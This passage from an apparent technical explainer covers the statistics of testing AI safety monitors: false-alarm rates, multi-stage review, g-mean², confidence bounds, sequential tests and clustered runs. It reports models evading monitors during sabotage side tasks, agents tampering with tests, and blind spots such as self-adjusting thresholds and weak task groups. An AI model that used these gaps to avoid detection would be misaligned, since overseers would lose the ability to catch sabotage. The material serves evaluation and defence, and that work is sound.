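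The developer should then measure recall with the alarm threshold set for a 0.05% false-positive rate. A monitor that misses 7.5% of completed side tasks at a 5% false-positive rate might miss 30% at 0.05%, and the developer should compare the 30% with the pass mark. If the miss rate is too high, the developer can improve the monitor, pay for more review, or give more of the reviewers' time to the runs that could do the most damage. If only 50,000 of the daily runs have access to sensitive systems, 500 reviews a day would allow a 1% false-positive rate on those runs.

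Published figures suggest that companies already run monitors with false-positive rates far below 5%. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and none from real use reached the highest severity. Even if there were only ten million runs, 1,000 alerts would be 0.01% of them, while a 5% false-positive rate would have produced about 500,000 false alarms.

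The 0.01% figure is not a false-positive rate, because many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. It also doesn't measure recall. OpenAI's evidence for recall is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. This is mildly reassuring, but employees would probably not notice, and so not report, a well-hidden side task.

How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on what each alarm triggers. Under the process described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a highest-priority alert about one of the company's own training or testing runs pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A false alarm of this kind takes up three teams' time or stops legitimate work,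 so a company could tolerate very few. With a million runs a day, one false page a day would be a rate of 0.0001%.

False alarms can also interrupt users outside the company. OpenAI's monitor for external use of GPT-6 Astra can automatically pause or end a conversation when it detects a potentially severe problem. Users of some products can read the explanation and resume, but conversations stopped through the API, the interface for software developers, cannot continue. The acceptable number of false alarms therefore depends on how much honest work OpenAI is willing to interrupt. OpenAI describes its alarm thresholds as conservative but does not publish them or the resulting false-positive rate.

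### Using several stages

A developer can get a low false-positive rate by passing suspicious runs through several monitors instead of relying on one extremely strict monitor. In OpenAI's setup for internal training and testing, classifiers first check the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They escalate possible problems to more capable and more expensive automated investigators, which look at the tool actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity.

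Suppose the first stage passes on 5% of honest runs and 98% of harmful ones, and the second stage flags 1% of the honest runs it receives and 92% of the harmful ones. Of a million honest runs, 50,000 reach the second stage and 500 reach a person. Recall for the whole system is 0.98 × 0.92, or about 90%.

The 1% false alarm rate has to be measured on honest runs that the first stage found suspicious. These are the hardest honest runs to clear. A second-stage monitor that flags 1% of ordinary work might flag 10% of them, which would mean 5,000 false alarms a day instead of 500. The evasion rate has to cover both stages, since a harmful run escapes if either one lets it through.

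Automated review is also limited by computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model usage it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads.

### Why a test can pass while the production system misses more

OpenAI's sabotage test for Astra defined evasion in two ways. The first was evading a high-recall monitor, which stands in for whether a reasonable monitor could detect the sabotage, "with little concern for low precision". The second was evading the company's production system, which gives each issue a priority and pages the security team only for the highest, P0. OpenAI found an evasion rate close to zero when the high-recall monitor could read the full record, but Astra had some success at avoiding a P0 alert from the production system.

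These results are compatible because the production system has to reserve its top alert for a small number of runs. It may score a run as somewhat suspicious and give it a lower priority, which counts as a catch under the first definition and a miss under the second. The worked example shows how large the effect could be. If a score of 0.1 triggers a flag but only a score of 0.7 pages someone, the same scores give an evasion rate of 2.5% for flags and 20% for pages.

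OpenAI tailored the high-recall monitor to the test environment, while the production monitor has to recognize many kinds of misbehavior across everything the company's models do.

A high-recall test is still useful, because it shows whether the record contains enough evidence to catch the model. If even a monitor tuned for high recall misses the side task, changing the alarm level of a similar monitor is unlikely to help. But a low evasion rate on such a test doesn't show that anyone would be alerted in time.

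A pass mark therefore needs to specify which alerts count as a catch. A low-priority flag that someone reads the next day may be enough for sabotage that takes weeks to do damage. But the next day is too late for copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company, so only an alert that pages someone or stops the run should count there.

OpenAI's researchers write in *Monitoring Monitorability* that recall matters most for safety once false-positive rates are not too high. In their experience, false positives have not been a big bottleneck for monitors that look for deception in internal coding work. They also expect their monitors to raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than in the tests, which are full of odd situations.

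These claims may be right, and the small number of alerts in IT Brief UK's report supports them. But the paper did not calibrate its monitors to a fixed false-positive rate on ordinary traffic and left that to future work. Its recall figures therefore don't show how much the monitors would catch at the false-positive rate the company uses.

### Errors in the alarm level

Even a carefully set false-alarm rate can miss its target by a wide margin. Suppose a tester aims for 5%, checks the monitor on 51 fresh honest runs and sees 3 flags. The observed rate of 5.9% is close to the target, but the two-sided 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 16%. In a service with a million honest runs a day, that range corresponds to roughly 12,000 to 160,000 false alarms a day.

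The error carries over to the evasion rate, since the alarm level determines which completed side tasks count as caught. METR notes in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* that even with 120 honest runs, only about 6 of them determine a 5% level. It estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling its own runs. With the alarm level held fixed, the confidence intervals for the share of uncaught runs were at most about 10 percentage points wide. When METR recalculated the level for each sample, which better reflects the uncertainty, the widest interval was about 50 points. An evasion rate reported with the narrower interval may look much more certain than it is.

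Honest runs that resemble one another make the false alarm rate harder to estimate. A tester learns less about ordinary work from twenty attempts at the same main task than from one attempt at each of twenty tasks. The ATLAS paper handles a similar problem by resampling whole data-taking runs instead of the short blocks within them, and an evaluator could resample whole main tasks for the same reason.

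#### Tied scores

Many monitors give scores in round numbers, and tied scores can make a target false-positive rate unreachable. If 170 of 200 honest runs score 0, 24 score 2 and 6 score higher, no threshold gives a rate of 5%, because flagging scores above 2 gives 3% and flagging scores of 2 or more gives 15%.

In *Early results on monitorability in QA settings*, METR aimed for a false alarm rate of 5%, but the actual rates were 3.5% for GPT-4o mini, 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.1% for GPT-4o. METR gives no reason for the gap, but tied scores on its 0 to 10 scale probably explain it. GPT-4o's threshold was 0, so it must have given about 98% of the honest answers the lowest possible score. The only lower threshold would have flagged every answer.

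A monitor that runs below its target false-alarm rate looks worse than it should, because its threshold for flagging is stricter. The remedy is to publish the achieved rate along with the target. Finer scores, or an average of several scores for each run, would break many of the tied scores.

#### Mislabeled runs

*Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* found that agents sometimes misbehaved without being told to, for instance by tampering with tests. Runs without a side task were therefore not always honest, and the project had to relabel its runs with the help of a language model.

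Runs labeled honest that contain real misbehavior push the alarm level too high. Suppose 6 of 200 runs labeled honest contain misbehavior and get the highest scores. A level that flags 10 of the 200 appears to have a false-positive rate of 5%. But only 4 of those 10 are false alarms, out of 194 honest runs, so the true rate is 2.1%. The tester could have used a lower level and caught more side tasks.

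OpenAI had a related problem with runs in which the model tried the side task and failed. The monitors often flagged these attempts, reasonably, but the tests counted the flags as false positives. *Monitoring Monitorability* filtered out some of these runs as a short-term solution. For calibration, it is simpler to leave out all failed attempts, as in the worked example, and have someone check the highest-scoring honest runs.

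#### Calibrating on live traffic

Measuring a very low false-positive rate requires more honest runs than a test can supply, so a developer may want to set the alarm threshold using real traffic. Nearly all of that traffic is honest, but the few harmful runs can have the highest scores, so this method limits total alarms rather than false alarms. If a million runs include ten harmful ones with the ten highest scores, a threshold that allows one alarm per million runs flags one of the ten and misses the other nine.

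Continually readjusting the threshold is riskier still. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) mathematically analyzes monitors that do this to hold their alarm rate at a target. The method controls false alarms even when the data shift, but it also adjusts to any slow change, harmless or not, so a gradual fault can go undetected while the alarm rate stays exactly on target. A model that slowly began to misbehave more often could go unnoticed in the same way, because the threshold would adjust to the new behavior. Keeping the threshold fixed between reviews, and having people investigate any rise in alarms before changing it, is safer.

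### Why OpenAI's combined score can't be a pass mark

OpenAI's combined score, g-mean², is recall multiplied by the true-negative rate (one minus the false-positive rate). The square root of that product is the geometric mean, which gives the score its name. OpenAI squares the mean to penalize failures more sharply and to keep the score close to recall when false alarms are rare. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags at random half the time scores 0.25.

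*Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025, chose g-mean² because it allows fair comparisons between models that misbehave at different rates. The more familiar F1 score, which combines precision with recall, is poor at this because precision depends on how common misbehavior is. In the blog post *CoT monitorability*, yongzx imagines five models that are equally easy to monitor, with recall and true-negative rate both at 99%, but that misbehave at different rates, from 90% of runs down to 1%. By the post's formula, F1 is 0.99 for the model that misbehaves most and 0.66 for the one that misbehaves least (the post gives 0.33 for the latter, apparently by mistake), so the safest model looks the hardest to monitor. G-mean² is 0.98 for all five.

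A useless monitor can also get a high F1. If 90% of the runs in a test contain misbehavior, a monitor that flags every run gets an F1 of 0.95.

So g-mean² is a reasonable choice for tracking models over time. But because it treats the two kinds of error as interchangeable, equal scores can hide a much wider gap in evasion than in the earlier example:

| | Recall | True-negative rate | g-mean² | Evasion rate | False alarms per million honest runs |
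|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 95% | 80% | 0.76 | 5% | 200,000 |
| Monitor B | 80% | 95% | 0.76 | 20% | 50,000 |

A g-mean² of 0.76 is compatible with any evasion rate from 0% to 24%. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues prefer g-mean² to F1 for their own monitoring tasks partly because positive and negative cases matter equally there. They don't matter equally in a release decision, where a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but a miss could mean successful sabotage. Ivanova and colleagues also report AUC, because g-mean² depends on how the threshold is tuned.

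A score that combines misses and false alarms can hide a difference in the miss rate. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested whether a monitor could tell that a nudge had changed a model's behavior. In three settings, recall was 46, 11 and 42 percentage points higher when the nudge was an explicit instruction than when it was implicit. The combined score, g-mean², was higher by 0.33, 0.01 and 0.34. In the second setting, it almost completely hides the 11-point difference in recall.

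OpenAI traced one of Astra's few higher scores, on impossible coding tasks, to the monitor's false alarms on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's chains of thought included hacks that it tried and then undid.

The problem mostly disappears when false alarms are rare for every model. In *Value Leakage* (2026), which examines how models' own values affect their answers, true-negative rates were at or near 100% throughout one test, so differences in g-mean² mostly reflected differences in recall. Readers can tell this only because the paper reports recall and true-negative rates separately.

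If g-mean² is at least 0.95, neither of its components can be below 95%, so the evasion rate and the false-positive rate are both at most 5%. That limit is too loose for a developer that can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 0.05%. At such low rates, false alarms barely affect g-mean². With recall at 90%, raising the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.5% lowers g-mean² only from 0.900 to 0.896, but it increases the number of false alarms per million honest runs from 500 to 5,000.

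Some of OpenAI's tests calculate the recall term differently. In these tests, the model answers questions with and without some influence, such as a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the influence affected the answer. Nobody can tell whether the model would have given a particular answer anyway, so OpenAI estimates the smallest share of the hinted answers that the hint must have caused. Any monitor that flags at least that share gets full marks for recall.

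OpenAI's example shows how much this can overstate a monitor's recall. A model picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must have caused at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71% of the hinted answers. In the example, the model follows the hint in 80% of cases, so the hint caused 94% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 71% of the hinted answers gets a recall of 100%, even though it has missed at least a quarter of the answers that the hint caused.

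*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that this recall term is an upper bound on true recall, and that more samples may not close the gap. The gap closes when the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint. The paper adds a second version of the score, based on a lower bound, to check whether apparent improvements from training are real.

Tests differ in how they calculate the true-negative rate. OpenAI's hint tests calculate it separately for runs with and without the hint and take the geometric mean of the two. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) counts either rate as 100% if there are no negative cases to measure it on. Another group of OpenAI's tests, which checks whether the chain of thought shows how the model solved a problem, has no clear negative cases, so the true-negative rate is always set to 100% and the score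 equals recall.

The headline figure in a system card averages g-mean² over all these tests. Guan and colleagues report results for side-task and similar tests with as few as three positive cases. With only three, a single miss lowers recall by 33 percentage points. Readers can't calculate from such an average what share of completed side tasks a monitor would miss at a false-positive rate the developer can tolerate.

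## How many test runs does a pass require?

To show with 95% confidence that a model's evasion rate is below 5%, a tester needs at least 59 completed side tasks, and the monitor has to catch every one. A pass mark of 1% requires 299, and a mark of 0.1% requires 2,995. These are the minimums when runs are independent. Most tests repeat a small set of tasks, so each run provides less information than an independent run would. These tests therefore need more runs and, above all, more tasks.

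### Comparing the bound with the pass mark

In the worked example, the monitor missed 12 of 160 completed side tasks, an evasion rate of 7.5%. Another 160 runs of the same model could easily have produced 8 misses or 16. If a developer compared the observed rate with the pass mark, a model whose true rate was exactly at the mark would pass about half the time.

The upper confidence bound allows for this kind of luck. For 12 misses in 160, the bound is 11.9%, because a model with a true rate of 11.9% would get 12 or fewer misses only 5% of the time. A model should pass when this bound, not the observed rate, is below the pass mark. The model in the example would pass at a mark of 12% but fail at 10%, even though its observed rate of 7.5% is below both.

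Another way to apply the rule is to ask how often a model exactly at the pass mark would do this well. A model with a true miss rate of 10% would have 12 or fewer misses in 160 runs about 18% of the time. That is far more than 5%, so the test hasn't ruled out 10%. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses the same exact binomial test to certify rules for cutting a model's reasoning short. Because it tries many candidate rules on the same questions, it arranges the tests to keep the chance of approving any unsafe rule below a set level. A developer that tries several alarm levels on the same runs needs a similar correction, because each try is another chance to pass by luck.

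### The smallest possible test

The shortest test that can show anything is one with no misses. If a model's true evasion rate is p, the monitor catches any one completed side task with probability 1 − p, and it catches n independent ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants a model at the pass mark to get through at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a pass mark of 5%, that is −2.996 ÷ −0.0513, or 58.4, which rounds up to 59.

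Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3 ÷ p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works in reverse, so if n runs produce no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3 ÷ n. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require companies to use the rule to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

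Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact upper bound on the event rate for any confidence level. With no events in n patients, it is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. They warn that a small trial without side effects leaves a lot of uncertainty about a treatment's safety. With no evasions, a pass mark of 5% would take 45 runs at 90% confidence and 90 runs at 99%.

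A tester can also allow a miss, at the price of more runs.

| Pass mark | Completed side tasks needed, no misses | Needed with one miss allowed | Attempts needed for the no-miss test if the model completes 80% | Attempts needed if it completes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 74 | 295 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 374 | 1,495 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 3,744 | 14,975 |

Making the pass mark ten times stricter takes about ten times as many runs. The extra runs are practical for short tasks but not for coding jobs that take an agent hours, and this method cannot establish rates far below 0.1%.

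The last two columns are averages, because the number of completions varies. It's simplest to keep running until the model has completed the required number of side tasks. This doesn't bias the result as long as the decision to stop depends only on completions, not on misses.

### Which confidence bound to use

Statisticians have several ways to calculate an upper bound, and the choice matters most when there are few misses. The next table applies five of them to a test with no misses. The last column shows how often a model with a true rate of exactly 5% would pass the shortest test that each method allows.

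| Method | Upper bound for 0 misses in 59 | Shortest no-miss test for a 5% mark | Chance that a 5% model passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson (exact) | 4.95% | 59 runs | 4.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 4.87% | 58 runs | 5.1% |
| Wilson | 4.38% | 52 runs | 6.9% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 3.19% | 38 runs | 14% |
| Normal approximation | 0% | 1 run | 95% |

The sample sizes above use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. The Bayesian bounds start from a prior, an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, while the Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%.

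The normal approximation is the familiar "plus or minus" error bar. Its width depends on the observed rate, so with no misses the width is zero, as if the evasion rate were known to be 0%. With one miss, the upper bound is still too low. For 1 miss in 59 runs, the approximation gives an upper bound of 4.5%, which would pass a 5% threshold, but the exact bound is 7.8%.

The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the approximation for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how badly it does in small ones. They simulated 80,000 evaluation datasets with 3 to 100 questions and checked how often the resulting intervals contained the true score. At 100 questions, the approximation's 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time.

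That shortfall is an average over true scores spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so it understates the problem for evasion rates near zero, where the approximation is much less accurate. If a model's true rate is 1%, a test of 100 runs has no misses 37% of the time. In those tests, the interval shrinks to a single point at 0% and excludes the true rate.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. This is good advice for reporting a score, where too wide an interval is as unhelpful as too narrow a one, but only the upper end matters in a release test. Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, point out that a good two-sided method may give poor one-sided bounds, because its errors at one end can offset its errors at the other. In their comparison, based on samples of 30, the coverage of Clopper-Pearson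 never fell below the stated confidence level, while that of the Jeffreys bound fell well below it for rates near 0% and 100%. Even the two methods they preferred had coverage of only about 88% and 90% at some rates.

Clopper-Pearson is the safer choice for a pass mark because it guarantees that a model at the mark passes at most 5% of the time. Some regulators require exact intervals for the same reason, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013). The shortest test for a 5% mark takes seven more runs with Clopper-Pearson than with Wilson.

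### Good models often fail small tests

The 59-run test is good at stopping bad models but also stops many good ones. A model with a true evasion rate of 1%, a fifth of the 5% pass mark, has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a miss (0.99⁵⁹), so a developer using this test would hold it back about 45% of the time.

A test's operating characteristic curve plots the chance of passing against the true rate. For the 59-run test, the curve starts at 100% for a model that never evades the monitor and drops immediately: 94% at a true rate of 0.1%, 74% at 0.5%, 55% at 1%, 30% at 2% and 5% at the pass mark. Ideally the curve would stay high until just before the pass mark and then fall off a cliff. Longer tests that allow a few misses come closer to this:

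| Misses allowed | Runs | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% | 5% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% | 5% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% | 5% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% | 63% | 5% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% | 70% | 5% |

A model whose true evasion rate is at the pass mark is equally likely to pass any of the five tests, so allowing misses does not make a test more lenient. The extra runs only make the result depend less on luck.

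Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, recommends that US military testers choose, before a test, one failure rate that should pass and one that should fail. Truett gives an example of testing without choosing both rates, in which the requirement is at most 10% failures and the test has 50 trials. A system that fails only 5% of the time passes 54% of such tests if two failures are allowed and 28% if only one is.

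The number of trials depends largely on the gap between the two rates. In another of Truett's examples, a system with a 10% failure rate should pass and one with a 20% failure rate should be rejected, with at most a 10% chance of error either way. That takes 86 trials. If a system with a 15% failure rate should also be rejected, it takes 288.

In an evasion test with a 5% pass mark, 153 runs are enough if the developer expects the model's true evasion rate to be about 1%. If the developer expects 2% and wants at least a 90% chance of passing, the test needs 311 runs, with up to 9 misses allowed. A developer that skips this calculation may see a good model fail and be strongly tempted to repeat the test until it passes.

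### Stopping early

Most of these runs are unnecessary when a model is clearly good or clearly bad. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test, which checks the results after every run and stops when the evidence is strong enough.

Suppose a model with a 1% evasion rate should pass and one with a 5% rate should fail. The tester keeps a running score that starts at zero. The monitor catches 95% of the worse model's completed side tasks and 99% of the better model's, so each catch adds ln(0.95 ÷ 0.99), or −0.041. Each miss is five times as likely with the worse model, so it adds ln(5), or 1.609. The model passes when the score falls to −2.89 and fails when it rises to 2.25. The tester chooses these limits to give about a 5% chance of passing the worse model and at most about a 10% chance of failing the better one.

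A model passes after 71 runs if it has no misses, and each miss adds 40 runs to the number required. It fails if it has a second miss by run 25, a third by run 65 or a fourth by run 105.

| | Fixed test, 153 runs | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | 93% | about 94% |
| Chance of passing at a true rate of 5% | 5% | about 5% |
| Average runs at a true rate of 1% | 153 | about 105 |
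| Average runs at a true rate of 5% | 153 | about 62 |

The sequential test has about the same error rates but needs roughly a third fewer runs for the good model and 60% fewer for the bad one. Models with evasion rates between those two can need more than 153 runs, so the tester should set a maximum in advance and fail any model that reaches it without a decision.

Checking a fixed test several times and stopping at the first pass makes a wrongful pass more likely. Suppose a tester looks at the results after 59, 93, 124 and 153 runs, allowing 0, 1, 2 and 3 misses respectively. Each check alone passes a model with a 5% miss rate at most 5% of the time, but together they pass it about 11% of the time. Wald's test avoids this by requiring more evidence from the start, so a model with no misses needs 71 runs to pass instead of 59.

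Early stopping is particularly risky when the important event is rare, because the test may end before the event happens. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents early-stopping software that adjusts for this. When a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, the software makes its uncertainty interval five times wider before checking whether to stop. This reduces the risk, but five is a default setting and does not guarantee an error rate as Wald's method does.

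### Why 3,000 runs may be worth only 98

Everything so far assumes that runs are independent, which is rarely true in tests with hidden tasks. A side task that gets past the monitor once will probably do so on the hundredth attempt too, so, as with honest runs, repeated attempts at one task reveal little about other tasks.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

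Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. If ρ is 0, runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and if ρ is 1, every run of a task gives the same result. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would give the same amount of information.

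With 30 tasks, 100 runs each and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3, or 30.7. The 3,000 runs therefore provide about as much information as 98 independent ones. If the monitor caught all of them, the upper bound on the evasion rate would be about 3.0%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent runs.

More repetition barely helps:

| Runs per task (30 tasks, ρ = 0.3) | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
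|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 90 | 56 |
| 10 | 300 | 81 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 98 |
| No limit | No limit | 100 |

The equivalent number of independent runs cannot exceed the number of tasks divided by ρ. To meet a 1% pass mark with no misses, a tester needs the equivalent of 299 independent runs, which requires at least 90 tasks at this ρ. With 10 runs per task, the tester needs 111 tasks and 1,110 runs, far fewer than the 3,000 runs that fell short.

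Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the ceiling by separating the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test questions from the uncertainty that comes from randomness in the model's answers. Repeating questions reduces only the second. In Miller's example, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third and asking four times halves it, but no amount of repetition can reduce it by more than two thirds. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found in safety tests that sampling each prompt more than about 20 to 50 times adds little precision.

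#### How large the correlation is in practice

Miller also calculated the effect on real benchmarks, using Anthropic models. DROP is a reading test with several questions about each passage, and accounting for that grouping tripled the standard error. The test's 9,622 questions therefore give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by only 10%.

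*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the design effect directly. One of the benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, has many variants of each school math problem, all made from the same template. The standard deviation of the model's score was 2.7 percentage points when Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when the sample was 10 variants of each of 10 templates. Error bars that ignored the templates were the same width for both samples, so the nominal 95% intervals for the 10-template sample contained the true score only 51% of the time.

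The correlation between variants was 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, the correlation between tasks from the same code repository was only about 0.04. Across that range, the 3,000 runs in the example could be equivalent to between about 40 and about 600 independent runs. A tester therefore has to estimate ρ for the tasks in question rather than use a typical value.

Ignoring the problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. With errors that far off, the effective sample size is between a sixth and a third of the apparent one. The paper resamples whole questions because its paraphrases of one question are not independent.

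#### Estimating the correlation when there are no misses

A test with no misses gives no information about ρ, because every run of every task has the same result. Liu and Kott follow a convention of using the full sample size when the data show no variation. In an evasion test, the error from this convention would understate the possible evasion rate. If the monitor caught all 3,000 runs on 30 tasks, the upper bound would be 0.1%, as if all the runs were independent.

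Results from earlier models are a better source for ρ. Qiu used the public results of 10 randomly chosen coding systems to predict how much precision a test of the others would lose if it drew tasks from fewer repositories. For a typical system among the other 119, the prediction was within 3% in most of the designs tested. But ρ varied widely between systems, and a new model may hide well on tasks where its predecessor did not. A cautious tester would therefore use a value from the high end of earlier results.

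A tester without earlier results can count each task once, however many times the model ran it. If the monitor misses nothing on 30 tasks, the upper bound on its miss rate is 9.5%. This bound is pessimistic unless runs of the same task are nearly identical, but it doesn't require the tester to guess how similar they are.

When there are misses, the tester can divide both the runs and the misses by the design effect and calculate the exact bound from the reduced counts, a method Liu and Kott describe for surveys. With 30 misses in 3,000 runs and a ρ of 0.3, the bound is about 4.7%. Treating the runs as independent would give 1.4%.

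Clustered error bars calculated only from the test's own data are less reliable when there are few tasks. Qiu found that resampling whole templates gave 85% coverage with 10 templates, and resampling whole repositories gave 53% coverage for programming tasks drawn from two repositories. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual clustered error bars also failed in small samples, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

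#### What counts as the same task

Evasion tests combine main tasks with side tasks, so a test with many combinations can still have few side tasks. OpenAI's workspace-escape test, in which GPT-6 Astra never evaded the full-context monitor, used 40 coding tasks and 10 vulnerable sandboxes. The test would provide evidence from up to 40 cases if the outcome depended mostly on the coding task, but only 10 if it depended entirely on the sandbox. With no misses in 10 cases, the upper bound on the evasion rate is 26%.

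The side task usually matters more, because it determines what the monitor has to find. A tester can check this by calculating ρ for each grouping on earlier results, then using the grouping that gives the smaller effective sample.

OpenAI's test of deliberate underperformance had a similar structure, with three samples for each of 50 coding tasks and 400 multiple-choice questions. The company reports 95% Wilson intervals. If these intervals treat the three samples as independent, they are too narrow. With a ρ of 0.3, for example, 150 samples from 50 tasks would give about as much information as 94 independent ones.

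### When a pooled rate hides a weak group

A large, varied test can still mislead if the monitor is strong on most side tasks and very weak on a few. *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) shows how large the difference can be, using 1,095 runs in which an agent cheated on a command-line task by passing the automatic checker without doing the intended work, and 984 honest runs.

The weak group was 251 runs, about 23% of the cheating runs, which one monitor caught with the full context and a second monitor missed when it saw only the actions. In the other 77%, the agent's actions alone revealed the cheating, or the runs did not meet the criteria for the weak group. To measure how much the monitors relied on the agent's written reasoning, the researchers had another model alter that reasoning and left every command and output unchanged. They then scored the altered runs with the second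 monitor, this time giving it the full context.

| | Caught with original reasoning | Caught with altered reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 150 caught runs | 98% | 73% |
| Weak group, 209 runs | 96% | 4% |

The monitor's evasion rate on altered runs was 27% in the mixed sample and 96% in the weak group. The mixed figure mostly reflects the weak group's share of the sample. A 92-point fall in the catch rate for 23% of runs lowers the average by 21 points, close to the observed 25. Before the experiment, the researchers had decided to count the attack as successful if the first monitor's pooled catch rate fell by 30 points. It fell by 22, so the attack failed by that criterion.

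The result is fairly robust. The weak group made up 10% to 44% of the runs, depending on which monitors and false-positive rates defined it, but its catch rate always fell by 82 to 94 points. In a smaller sample, a neutral paraphrase of the reasoning lowered the rate only from 91% to 85%, so editing alone did not cause the larger drop.

But the 96% comes from reasoning that a separate model had altered, so it doesn't estimate how often a real agent would escape. When Shiromani and Richter told live agents to cheat on 27 tasks, a monitor calibrated for each model caught all 127 cheating runs, and it still caught 124 after the same alteration. The arithmetic still applies to release tests. If a monitor misses every side task of one type and that type makes up 3% of the test, the overall evasion rate can be 3%, and with enough runs the model will pass a 5% threshold.

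The remedy is to define groups of side tasks before the test and calculate a separate bound for each, which requires more runs. If a weak group accounts for 23% of completed side tasks, the tester needs about 258 completions to get 59 in that group. Adding side tasks of the suspect type takes fewer extra runs than enlarging the whole test. The tester must decide separately how to combine the groups' results into one verdict.

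### Errors by the grader

The count of misses also depends on the grader, the program or model that decides whether the agent completed the side task. A grader can make a monitor look worse than it is. OpenAI reviewed the apparent misses in one test of whether the model Astra asked for permission before certain actions. Most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader, for instance about which file operation had required permission, rather than hidden reasoning.

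Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. If the agent completes a side task and neither the monitor nor the grader notices, the run counts as a failed attempt and drops out of the calculation. In the worked example, the grader found no completed side task in 40 runs. If 4 of those were unnoticed completions, the evasion rate would be 16 out of 164, or 9.8%, instead of 7.5%. It is therefore worth having a reviewer check by hand the unflagged runs that the grader marked as failures.

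Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to adjust a pass mark when a language model does the grading. Suppose it correctly recognizes a share TPR of the real misses and wrongly reports a miss in a share FPR of the other runs. A model exactly at the pass mark α would then appear to have a rate of:

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

If the grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, a pass mark of 5% becomes 6.4%. If it never reports a false miss but overlooks a fifth of real misses, the mark has to fall to 4%.

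In practice the tester has to estimate both error rates from a sample that people have labeled, so Feng and colleagues make the pass mark stricter to allow for that uncertainty. When the pass mark is already low, this can make passing almost impossible. With a pass mark of 1%, the same grader, 10,000 graded runs and a human-labeled sample of 50 misses and 200 other runs, the adjusted mark is 2.9%, and the allowance for uncertainty lowers it to about 1.2%. But the grader's false reports would give even a model that never evaded the monitor a measured rate of about 2%, so it would fail almost every time. If the sample had 2,000 runs without a miss instead of 200, the mark would rise to about 2.3%, and such a model would usually pass.

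The grader's error rates may also change with the model under test. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared three language models' verdicts on coding agents' work with software test results. The judges accepted work that failed the tests more often when the agent was more capable, with rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.90. A developer that calibrates its grader on last year's model may therefore underestimate the grader's errors on this year's, so it should label a fresh sample for each release.

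A program that inspects the final state of the files or services, as in OpenAI's sabotage test, avoids much of this trouble. Side tasks that a program can check are worth choosing, at least for pass marks of 1% or lower.

### Too few completed side tasks

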